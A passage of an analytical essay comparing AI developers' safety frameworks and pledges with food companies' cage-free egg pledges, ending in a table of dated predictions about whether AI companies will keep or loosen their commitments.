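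Politics may make AI developers harder to influence. Animal Charity Evaluators expects campaigns to be weaker where a few producers control most of the supply or where the product is strategically important to a government, and both are true of advanced AI.

AI standards also change much faster. A 2015 promise to buy only cage-free eggs means much the same in 2026, whereas Anthropic put three new versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy into effect between 29 April and 8 July 2026. Some changes are necessary, because a test designed for an older model may reveal little about a new one. But frequent changes let a company lower a standard it is about to miss, and outsiders have to compare several versions to notice.

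Missing a deadline matters more for AI pledges than for egg pledges. A grocer that goes cage-free in 2032 instead of 2025 leaves hens in cages for seven more years, but from then on its suppliers' hens are as well off as if it had been on time. If thieves copy a dangerous model before its developer improves security, improving it later doesn't undo the theft. Food companies eventually met 93% of their older egg pledges, many perhaps years late, but the same rate would be much less reassuring for AI security pledges.

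Laws have followed the AI pledges more quickly than they followed the cage-free pledges. California's law requiring safety frameworks took effect about 20 months after the Seoul summit, while the first cage-free sales bans took effect more than six years after McDonald's made its pledge. So far, though, the AI laws mostly require developers to publish and report, which were already the easiest promises to keep. The egg laws required the expensive step of switching to cage-free eggs.

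### Predictions

The table lists predictions about AI developers based on the egg and broiler record. The confidence levels are rough judgments, and each prediction runs to the end of 2028 unless the table gives another date.

| Prediction | Finding behind it | Confidence | What would refute it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developers will keep more of their promises to publish something by a date than of their promises to hold back a model | Restaurants, for which cage-free eggs added little to the price of a meal, did better than grocers | 90% | They keep promises to hold back models at least as often |
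| Developers will usually loosen a costly promise within a year of the point where it would apply | Kroger and Ahold Delhaize moved their deadlines, and other companies withdrew dozens of pledges | 75% | In most cases, the requirement stays the same or gets stricter |
| Developers will meet the easier parts of their frameworks and put off the hardest security measures | Companies gave broilers more space and light but mostly kept fast-growing breeds | 80% | Independent audits find that developers meet the hardest security measures as often as the rest |
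| At least 90% of the developers covered by New York's law will have published a framework by January 2028 | Target sells only cage-free eggs in Michigan, where the law requires it, but not in Chicago | 90% | More than one in ten has not |
| No leading developer will keep a finished model off the market for more than six months under a voluntary promise while a competitor sells an equally capable one | Most big grocers kept selling caged eggs while their competitors did | 75% | One clear case |
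| Anthropic will publish its planned framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027 | Hotel groups did better in hotels they managed than in franchised ones | 80% | No framework by that date |
| That framework will not set a limit on Anthropic's own development that applies whatever its competitors do | Walmart made its pledge depend on supply, price and demand | 80% | It sets one |

The last two predictions concern a plan that Anthropic announced in October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). Together they test whether a company will keep an easy promise to publish while avoiding a harder promise to slow down. Anthropic may change its roadmap goals, and its archive of former goals includes "meaningfully modified" goals as well as completed ones. For this test, a postponed date should count as a miss.

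The Seoul results and Anthropic's withdrawn promise to pause fit the first two predictions in the table, and the low scores for protecting model weights fit the third. All of this was known before the predictions were written, so only new cases can count as successes for them.

OpenAI's case is still partly open. In August 2026 the company was rewriting its Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or reaching the framework's critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The timing fits the prediction about costly promises, but the rewrite may not weaken the framework, since OpenAI was tightening its monitoring and security at the same time. Comparing what the old and new versions require for a model at the Critical level would test this.

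Most of these predictions also follow from the ordinary assumption that companies prefer cheap promises to expensive ones. They could all come true without showing that the egg record is a particularly good guide to AI pledges. To show that, the record would have to predict something that common sense does not, such as how many companies catch up after missing a deadline.

Food companies met roughly a third of their overdue egg pledges within about a year. At that pace, about two of the eight companies that missed the Seoul deadline would have published a framework between March and December 2025, but none did. If the eight acted independently at the food companies' pace, there would still be about a 9% chance of none publishing, so this is only weak evidence that AI developers are slower than food companies to meet overdue pledges.
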